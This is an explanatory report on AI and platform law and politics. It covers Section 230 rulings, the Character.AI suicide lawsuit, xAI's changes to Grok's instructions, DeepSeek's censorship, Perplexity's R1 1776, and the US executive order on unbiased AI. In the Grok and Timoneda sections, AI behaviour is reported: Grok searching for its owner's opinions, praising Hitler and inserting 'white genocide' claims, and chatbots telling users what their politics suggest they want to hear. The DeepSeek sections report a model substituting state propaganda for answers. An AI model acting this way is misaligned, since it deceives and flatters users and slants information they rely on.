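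The state's highest court upheld the dismissal on 23 November 2026 by four votes to three, but avoided this reasoning. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that the court held the murders were not a foreseeable consequence of how Meta, Google and Reddit had designed their platforms. Only the claims against other services, including Discord and 4chan, failed under Section 230. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, notes that the majority limited its ruling to cases in which a platform allegedly harmed a user who then harmed others. A user who sues over her own addiction could still win in New York.

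Many such users are suing elsewhere. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that Meta could not immediately appeal a lower court's refusal to grant it immunity. The court allowed about 2,400 addiction lawsuits to continue but did not decide whether Section 230 bars them. The same month, Meta asked the Supreme Court to interpret Section 230 in a case from Nevada (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

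### Whether an operator can claim both protections

Together, these rulings put operators in an awkward position.

| How the feed works | First Amendment | Section 230 in the Ninth Circuit | Section 230 under *Anderson* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It applies the operator's content standards | Protects the operator's choices | Protects the operator unless it helped make the content unlawful | Does not cover claims about the recommendation |
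| It responds only to users' behaviour | Undecided by the Supreme Court | Protects the operator | Unclear, because *Moody* did not cover such feeds |

An operator that defends its feed as expression can no longer claim that the feed has no point of view, and in the Third Circuit it may also lose Section 230 immunity. If it instead describes the feed as only reflecting its users, it keeps that immunity in most courts but may lose First Amendment protection. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a law firm's commentary, reaches much the same conclusion about algorithms that only surface what users have posted.

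The usual reply is that the two laws address different things, so both can protect the same recommendation. The First Amendment applies when the government interferes with an expressive choice, and Section 230 applies when a lawsuit would hold the operator responsible for information that somebody else provided. An editor who selects readers' letters is exercising the newspaper's judgement, but the readers still wrote the letters. Print newspapers can be liable for defamatory letters, as EFF, a digital rights group, points out, and Section 230 removes that liability online. Publishers select and arrange other people's words, so it would be odd if doing the same made an operator lose the protection that Congress gave to publishers.

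The history of the Prodigy case makes this reply persuasive, and the reply is enough to defeat *Anderson*'s inference from *Moody*, but it does not settle every claim about a recommendation. Nelson agrees that the tests are distinct and says that neither his court nor the Supreme Court has reconciled them, yet he would still let people sue over the recommendation itself. Nylah's death depended on the content of the video, since a cooking video would not have hurt her, but also on TikTok's choice to show it to a ten-year-old who had not asked for it. The Fourth Circuit treats such a claim as being about the content, the Third Circuit treats it as being about the choice, and *Moody* does not determine which is right.

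Section 230 also doesn't require an operator to pretend that it has no preferences. A company can say that it promotes reliable news and also that it played no part in making a particular post defamatory. This would be harder to argue if the company had singled out that post. Nelson suggested waiting for a case in which a platform raises or lowers posts because of its own values. An override like the reported boost to Elon Musk's posts would be much harder to defend as a neutral tool than a weight that applies to everyone.

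### Chatbots and Garcia v. Character Technologies

A chatbot composes its answers, so its operator has more trouble attributing them to somebody else. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. He had been talking with its characters for months. The company argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

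In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, declined to accept this so early in the case. She drew on Barrett's doubts about AI and found that the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model are speech. She did allow it to assert its users' right to receive speech, and she let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. It remains one trial judge's provisional view, and it left open whether fuller evidence would show the output to be speech.

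### Responsibility without control, and control without responsibility

These courts attributed harmful recommendations to the operator or to the people who wrote the posts, or they traced the harm to a criminal who acted on what he saw. None of them treated the algorithm itself as a speaker or a defendant. An algorithm can produce a particular result that its operator did not choose and could not have predicted, but this limited independence has not made the algorithm answerable for anything.

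Handing editorial decisions to an AI may even leave the operator more exposed. If Barrett's doubts are justified, the company could lose the constitutional argument that the results are its own expression, and legislators would have more freedom to regulate its feed. Similarly, Conway doubted in her ruling that anyone was speaking, so Character Technologies lost a defence and still faced the lawsuit.

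Under the neutral tools cases, a company can control a recommender without being liable for what it promotes. Meta could have changed Facebook's ranking in Myanmar at any time, and the Ninth Circuit assumed for the purposes of the appeal that the ranking had promoted hatred. Meta was still not liable to the Rohingya under American law because other people had written the posts. Authorship matters less in European law, since the Digital Services Act's duties on the risks of recommenders apply regardless of who wrote the content.

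## Grok, DeepSeek and the views of a chatbot's maker

A chatbot's maker can influence both what its answers include and how they are worded. Much of the suspicion about this falls on Grok and DeepSeek. Grok is made by Elon Musk's xAI, which also built the model that ranks X's feed. DeepSeek is made by a Chinese company of the same name and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run or retrain the model. Critics say that Grok repeats Musk's opinions and that DeepSeek repeats the Chinese government's.

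### Whether models share their makers' outlook

Political questionnaires are an unreliable guide to a chatbot's leanings, because small changes in the wording of a question can change the answer. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, instead looked at how 19 models described 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They scored each description in two steps:

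1. They gave the model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", with no hint that they were interested in its opinion.
2. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

The researchers converted the scale to numbers from 0 to 1, so that "neutral" became 0.5. Each figure had tags for causes he or she supported or opposed, such as the European Union or nationalisation, and the researchers averaged each model's scores over the figures with the same tag. To compare regions, they subtracted each region's overall average, so that a group of models that rated everyone highly would not appear to favour any particular cause.

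How favourably the models described political figures varied with the maker's region and the language of the prompt. American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and sustainability, and Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. In China, Baidu's model was closer to the official line than Alibaba's, possibly because Baidu sells mainly to the domestic market.

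These differences are correlations, and Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify the causes. A Chinese company differs from an American one in its staff, its laws, its customers and the text it trains on, so we cannot tell from the scores which of these matters. The owner's politics explain the American results particularly poorly, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok even though Musk has accused OpenAI of making its chatbot too "woke". The scores are also uncertain because each model judged its own descriptions, so two models could write the same paragraph about Snowden and rate it differently.

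### The text a model learns from

Developers first pre-train a model by adjusting its parameters to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The model picks up the claims and phrases that are common in that text, so the developer's choice of text can affect the views the model expresses. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a model for European languages filtered Russian-language pages on certain topics, because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's.

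People who have no part in building a model can also influence it by filling the web with text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or curated, and searched for long matching passages in CulturaX, a public training dataset. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of the material.

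To measure the effect, the researchers gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, extra pre-training on Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

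Commercial models show signs of the same influence. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in both Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that had nothing to do with China. In a test of 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their language, models' answers in a country's own language tended to be more favourable to its government where the press was less free. The comparison between countries cannot prove that state media is the cause, and nobody outside the companies can check by retraining a commercial model without it. But the Llama experiment makes that explanation plausible, and Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been unintentional.

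The Chinese Communist Party may have affected OpenAI's product by publishing a great deal of text, even though it has no power over the company's engineers. Languages with little text online are the most exposed to this kind of influence. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, which is spoken mainly in western China. Chatbots can also influence one another through text on the web. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that some of the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

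### Ratings, principles and instructions

Pre-training produces a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. To fix this in post-training, developers first train the model on questions paired with good answers. Then people, or another AI model, rank several answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers like those ranked highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so chatbots learn to agree with users and can also pick up the raters' opinions.

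David Rozado compared models before and after this stage in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). He gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, and most came out left of centre. Five models that had only been through pre-training scored near the centre on average, but their answers were often incoherent, so this is weak evidence that post-training caused the lean. His other experiment is more convincing, because he could move models left or right as he chose by giving them a modest amount of extra training on politically slanted text.

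Some developers also write down principles for the raters to apply. OpenAI calls its document a Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, then trained one model on the results and another on Anthropic's own list. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, such as age and disability, but the two models had similar political leanings. A different set of principles can therefore change a model's behaviour without changing its politics, at least when the principles aren't aimed at politics.

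The last stage needs no training. Before each conversation, the operator gives the model a block of text called a system prompt, which might tell it to be concise, avoid a subject or distrust certain sources. The operator can rewrite these instructions in minutes, but they do not always work as intended. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found conflicting claims. Some papers reported that instructions reduced bias or unsafe answers, while others reported that models did not follow them or that the instructions introduced new biases.

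### Grok's instructions and its owner

When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he promised a "maximum truth-seeking AI" as an alternative to chatbots he thought were trained to be politically correct. His promise is a claim to aim-relative neutrality, with truth as the aim. That aim gives some guidance on questions of fact, but much less on which facts to mention first or what to say when people disagree about values. Somebody at xAI has to decide those things, and several of the decisions became public in 2025.

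| Date | Instruction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation | Users found it, and xAI removed it and blamed an employee |
| May 2025 | Give a particular response on a political topic | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, and xAI called the change unauthorised |
| Early July 2025 | Do not avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Grok posted praise of Hitler two days later, and xAI removed the line |
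| Mid-July 2025 | Base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI | xAI added this after Grok had searched for Musk's opinions |

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions. This makes later changes easier to trace, but it does not show which line caused a given answer. In its apology for the July posts, xAI blamed a different set of instructions, which had told Grok to match the tone of the posts it replied to and not to worry about offending people.

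The best evidence that Grok depended on its owner is that it searched for Musk's opinions. In July 2025, users asked the newly released Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found nothing in Grok's instructions that told it to do so. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but that it should find out what xAI or Musk thought because xAI had built it.

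If that account is right, nobody at xAI had to put Musk's views into Grok. The model had learned who made it and had a tool for looking up his latest posts, so its answer could have changed whenever he changed his mind. xAI responded by adding an instruction to be independent, which it can just as easily delete.

The New York Times measured the effect of the 2025 changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under different versions of its instructions. Between May and 11 July, more than half of the answers moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The instructions clearly shifted Grok's politics, but less uniformly than an owner with an agenda might want. *Don't Change My View* (2025) ran a more controlled test by rewriting Grok 4's published instructions to favour a conservative Christian worldview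 while keeping their tone and structure. The paper's auditing method, which needs only the model's answers, still worked on instructions of this length and complexity.

Timoneda later compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. His scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked about a topic such as abortion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Grok 3 had adapted its position on abortion to suit both liberals and conservatives. Grok 4.3 still did so for conservatives, but it gave liberals centrist answers. It also adapted its position to suit conservatives on gun control, which they had not mentioned before. Its average position on abortion had stayed about the same, so a test that gave each version a single score would have missed the change. Timoneda cannot say what caused it, because the parameters and the instructions may both have changed between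 releases.

Grok's leanings also reach people who never talk to it, because xAI uses it to write an online encyclopedia, Grokipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares how Grokipedia and Wikipedia report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text put the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 1 for Grokipedia's. Such a large jump over one accurate phrase suggests the program is oversensitive. A better reason for concern is that Wikipedia's articles become less biased as more people revise them, whereas Grokipedia has a single author and has not reviewed its users' edits since about April 2026.

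### DeepSeek's answers about China

The main outside pressure on DeepSeek comes from the law. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question up to 100 times. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, while the five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

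Censored training text could explain some of this, since a model cannot repeat information that is missing from its training data. But if that were the whole explanation, the language of the question should matter more than the origin of the model. Pan and Xu found that models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger. That larger gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability cannot explain it either. The most likely explanation is that companies restrict their models to comply with the law, although the study compared existing models and could not test this directly.

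A company can apply such restrictions in its service, in the model itself or in both. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how DeepSeek's own service responded to 646 sensitive topics in early 2025. In some cases the service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. This kind of filter is part of the service, so a downloaded copy of the model does not include it.

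Other restrictions are in the model's parameters. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that DeepSeek's R1 model censored its answers even when people ran it on their own computers. They collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 would not answer properly, after discarding any that three other models treated as harmful. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but it skipped that step on these questions. In 97% of cases it gave a stock response praising China, and in the rest it refused outright. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan has always been part of China's "sacred territory". Because the researchers kept only questions that produced this behaviour, their figures show what form the censorship takes but not how common it is.

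The US government has run similar tests through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The underlying rates were low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's V3.1 model agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. The test covered only one government's narratives. CAISI also has a stake in the comparison, since it is part of the Commerce Department, and the Commerce Secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

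Newer models are not necessarily less censored. China Media Project (2025) called the May 2025 version of R1 DeepSeek's most strictly controlled release up to then. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025. Its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, much like those of the May version of R1, but with only 7% in English. An English speaker could therefore use Kimi for months and see little of the censorship that a Chinese speaker would meet. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the abilities and safeguards of a more recent Chinese model but includes no political test.

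### Perplexity's R1 1776

Because R1's parameters are public, another company could try to remove the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence. According to the directory entry *R1 1776* on There's AI For That, Perplexity identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, gathered about 40,000 user prompts in several languages, and trained the model on full answers with valid reasoning. Perplexity then had human and AI judges assess the model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, and announced that the model now gave "unbiased, accurate, and factual information".

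Perplexity's retraining apparently suppressed the model's old behaviour without erasing it. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision, the model answered freely, but a compressed copy, which stored each parameter less precisely to save memory, went back to refusing questions along Chinese Communist Party lines. This matters because people who run models on their own hardware often use compressed copies.

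Perplexity also had to decide what "unbiased" meant. It says on the page that accompanies the model, *R1 1776*, that judges measured how often the model evaded a question or gave an "overly sanitized" response. A model that passes this test by being frank about subjects the Chinese government censors could still favour one American party, or accept the US government's account of a dispute too readily, because the test did not measure either. Perplexity removed one government's restrictions, which is an improvement for anyone asking about Tiananmen Square, but it still chose which topics to test and what counted as a good answer.

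A more recent experiment suggests that censorship does not always pass from one model to the next. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the American company CTGT trained a new model for financial work on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China, while the new model's answer was that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT found no inherited censorship across 152 pairs of questions, but it tested only one pair of models and does not know why the censorship did not carry over.

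### What running a model yourself changes

Someone who runs an open-weight model becomes its operator and gains most of the means of controlling it, while the company that trained it remains the developer and keeps the rest.

| Influence on the answers | On the developer's service | On your own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer writes them and can change them at any time | You write them |
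| Filters outside the model | The developer can block a question or an answer | None, unless you add them |
| New versions | The developer decides when to switch | You keep the old version for as long as you like |
| Monitoring | The developer can record what you ask | Your questions can stay on your computer |
| Leanings in the parameters | Present | Present, unless you retrain the model |
| Choice of training text | The developer's | The developer's |

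Downloading a model gives users considerable protection against later changes. If Beijing tightened its rules, DeepSeek might have to alter its service, but copies that people had already downloaded would stay the same. Grok's users had no such protection in July 2025, when xAI rewrote the chatbot's instructions several times within weeks. However, a downloaded model becomes outdated, and anyone who replaces it with a newer one accepts whatever the developer has changed in the meantime. People who had downloaded the original R1 could avoid the stricter version of May 2025 only by doing without its improvements.

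Many people also lack the hardware to run the largest models, so they rent access from another company. That company writes the instructions, can record users' questions and may switch versions, so the user has exchanged one operator for another. Because several hosts can offer the same model, it is easier to leave a bad one.

Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) point out that DeepSeek publishes its parameters but not its training data, so a user who gets a strange answer cannot look up the training text that led to it. Outsiders can at least question the model as often as they like and retrain it. Unless it is retrained, DeepSeek's R1 will call Taiwan China's sacred territory even when it runs on a computer with no internet connection.

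## The US order for unbiased AI and the measurement of neutral answers

A large customer can also influence a chatbot's answers by refusing to buy models it considers slanted. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". To enforce the order, an agency needs a definition of an unbiased answer and a way to test for one. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several of each, and the same answer can pass one test and fail another.

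### What the order requires

The official text appears in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The two principles are:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

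Vendors can meet the last requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A company that instructed its model to favour one party could publish the instruction and argue that it had complied, although the demand for a nonpartisan tool would weaken that argument. The word "intentionally" also narrows the rule, so the order does not clearly forbid a slant that a model picks up by accident from its training text or raters.

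Supporters of the order can point to real failures. One AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. People of either party can recognise the first as inaccurate and the second as unequal treatment. The government is also spending taxpayers' money, and any buyer may specify what it wants. The order applies only to federal purchases and says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold to everyone else.

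Critics object that the order defines neutrality by naming ideas its drafters dislike. Its description of DEI includes the distortion of facts about race or sex, which the truth-seeking principle already rules out, but also "concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study and dispute these concepts, and a model could hardly discuss discrimination in hiring without mentioning them. The order names no conservative dogma. Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked what being free of such dogmas means in practice. WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* quotes a critic who wondered whether even the importance of measles vaccination now counts as politically charged, and who thought companies might adjust their models to protect federal contracts.

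Officials could still enforce the rule against both sides, since the phrase "such as" leaves room for other dogmas. But a vendor that reads the order has good reason to guard more carefully against complaints from the right than from the left, and that imbalance could itself produce a slant.

China's rules, by contrast, state the values that answers must uphold. Besides requiring "core socialist values", the measures of August 2023 bar public chatbots from producing content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. Under a technical standard of February 2024, each company compiles at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The company also compiles at least 500 questions that its model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes, and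 the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of them.

A Chinese developer therefore has a fairly clear idea of what the state wants, and no one has to claim that the result is neutral. An American vendor has far more freedom, because it can ignore the order unless it sells to the government. If it does, it has to guess what an official will consider dogma.

### From the order to the contracts

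Officials turned the order into contract terms over the following 15 months. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, did most of the drafting.

| Date | Document | What it requires on neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Executive order | Models must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" |
| December 2025 | Budget office's guidance | The same principle without the mention of DEI, plus documents from vendors |
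| March 2026 | GSA's first draft clause | Contractors must make "commercial efforts" to ensure that models comply |
| June 2026 | GSA's second draft | Contractors must ensure that models comply |
| October 2026 | GSA's final clause | Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget treated compliance largely as paperwork. Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can also request system prompts, details of content filters, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. They can ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, which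 would cover European and US state laws as well as Chinese censorship.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the guidance as a set of disclosure duties. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its purchasing staff.

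GSA's drafts were more demanding. The law firm Venable (2026) reported that the June version dropped the reference to DEI but barred contractors from embedding partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts. Jenner & Block, another law firm, noted that June's provisions on unbiased AI were stricter than March's because GSA had removed the words "commercial efforts". Many contractors resell or build on models that other companies trained. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) quotes a trade coalition as saying that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other organisations in calling the principles technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse.

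GSA gave way on much of this. The final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she could not interpret that phrase. Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October and that formal rulemaking will follow.

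The Pentagon took the opposite approach the same month, in a 20 October memo that called compliance with the order mandatory and gave purchasing staff template language to adapt to each contract (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells the same model through GSA and to the Pentagon may therefore face a duty of reasonable effort under its GSA contract and the original principles under its Pentagon contract.

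Under the executive order, if a vendor fails to comply with its contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. GSA's final clause caps this charge at 25% of the value of the agency's order, or $1 million on a $4 million order. The clause also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time.

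In the most prominent exclusion of an AI company, GSA removed Anthropic from its contract programmes after the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) traces the dispute partly to Anthropic's objection to allowing any lawful government use of its models. In August a federal judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The case was not about political slant, but it helps explain why vendors worry about vague terms that an agency can interpret as it likes.

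### Why neutrality comes in degrees

The order assumes that a developer can build a neutral model. Jillian Fisher and colleagues deny this in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025). They define political neutrality as the absence of bias, but people with different politics disagree about where the unbiased position lies. Developers also bring in political assumptions when they choose training data, design algorithms and learn from users. Phillips-Brown reached a similar conclusion about search engines, but his argument depends on some pages being incomparable in relevance, while theirs relies more on disagreement between people.

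Neutrality can be a matter of degree, as the philosopher Joseph Raz observed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A referee who favours the home team once in fifty decisions is not neutral, but is much closer to it than one who does so every time. Fisher and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should still aim for neutrality, and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table gives an invented example of each and its main drawback.

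| Approximation | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A chatbot declines to discuss abortion | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | Asked which party has the better tax policy, it explains how income tax works | The question goes unanswered |
| Reasonable pluralism | It gives the main arguments for and against a carbon tax | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It answers, then warns that the answer leans left | The model must recognise its own slant, and readers may ignore the warning |
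| Uniform neutrality | It follows one rule for socialists' and libertarians' questions alike | One rule may suit some subjects badly |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches each user's politics, whatever they are | Users hear what they already believe |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's instructions and known leanings | Few users will read them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose between chatbots with different leanings | Many will choose one that agrees with them |

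Several of these meanings of "neutral" conflict. A chatbot that mirrors its users cannot also give everyone the same balanced summary, and a market of openly partisan chatbots might be diverse even though none of them is neutral. The executive order requires both nonpartisan answers and system transparency, so it is unclear how an agency should treat a partisan model whose instructions are public. The list helps identify what somebody means by "neutral", but a buyer also needs to know how closely a given model fits that meaning.

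### Maximum equal approval

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure political neutrality. Drawing on the study of conflict and mediation, they start from the view that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people on both sides. They reject the idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's mind, because it would have to hide the facts most likely to persuade the user.

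Their standard, maximum equal approval, is for questions on which people hold conflicting values. A neutral answer is one that gets as much approval as possible from opposing sides, with the least difference between them. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the average approval of answer y on each side, from 0 to 1. One answer dominates another if it gets at least as much approval from both sides and more from at least one. The answers that no other answer dominates make up the Pareto frontier, P. The neutral answer is then:

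y* = the answer y in P with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Suppose someone asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour, and researchers collect ratings of five possible answers. The figures are invented.

| Answer | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the rise | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Argues against it | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 | Yes |
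| Gives both cases but leans towards the rise | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Gives both cases equally | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Declines to answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | No |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but all four other answers dominate it, so it is not on the frontier. Of the remaining answers, the one that gives both cases equally has the smallest gap.

The formula can favor an answer with much lower approval from one side for a slight gain in approval from the other. If the only two answers available had approval of 0.50 from each side, and 0.90 from one side and 0.49 from the other, neither would dominate and the rule would choose the first. One side's approval would be 0.40 lower so that the other's could be 0.01 higher. Stray and colleagues expect this to matter less in practice, because small changes of wording can produce many answers between any two. They also allow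 for other measures of balance, such as approval in proportion to the size of each side.

### What 7,434 Americans approved of

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 American policy issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue they adapted 10 questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly against. They collected eight answers to each question, for a total of 1,600. Five were the ordinary answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

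The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each issue, without knowing which model wrote it. The table shows the averages across all 20 issues, with the sides of each issue classed as more conservative or more liberal.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues on the frontier | Share of issues with maximum equal approval |
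|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

Four of the five models gave ordinary answers that were more popular with liberals than with conservatives, and GPT had the widest gap. Grok's answers were almost equally popular with both sides on average, but both sides liked them less than the balanced answers. Grok's gap also varied widely by topic, since its answers were more popular with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation. All five companies have since released newer models, so these scores may not apply to the chatbots people use now.

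The balanced answers did well on both parts of the definition. The two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. Approval was less than 10% lower for balanced answers than for one-sided answers that agreed with the reader, which scored about 0.75. When the researchers asked whether an answer was fair, the drop was 2% or less. The drop was much larger on abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%.

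This is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can approve of the same answer, but weaker evidence about which model is best on a given issue. Only about 186 people, split between two sides, rated each type of answer on each issue, so some winners may have come first by chance. The comparison also favours the balanced answers, because only they were generated with an instruction to present both sides. A user might get much of the same benefit by asking any of the models to do so.

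People were also less approving when the question was politically charged. This counts against tests that use carefully neutral questions, since real users may ask charged ones, such as why the other side is so stupid.

### How other tests would judge the same answer

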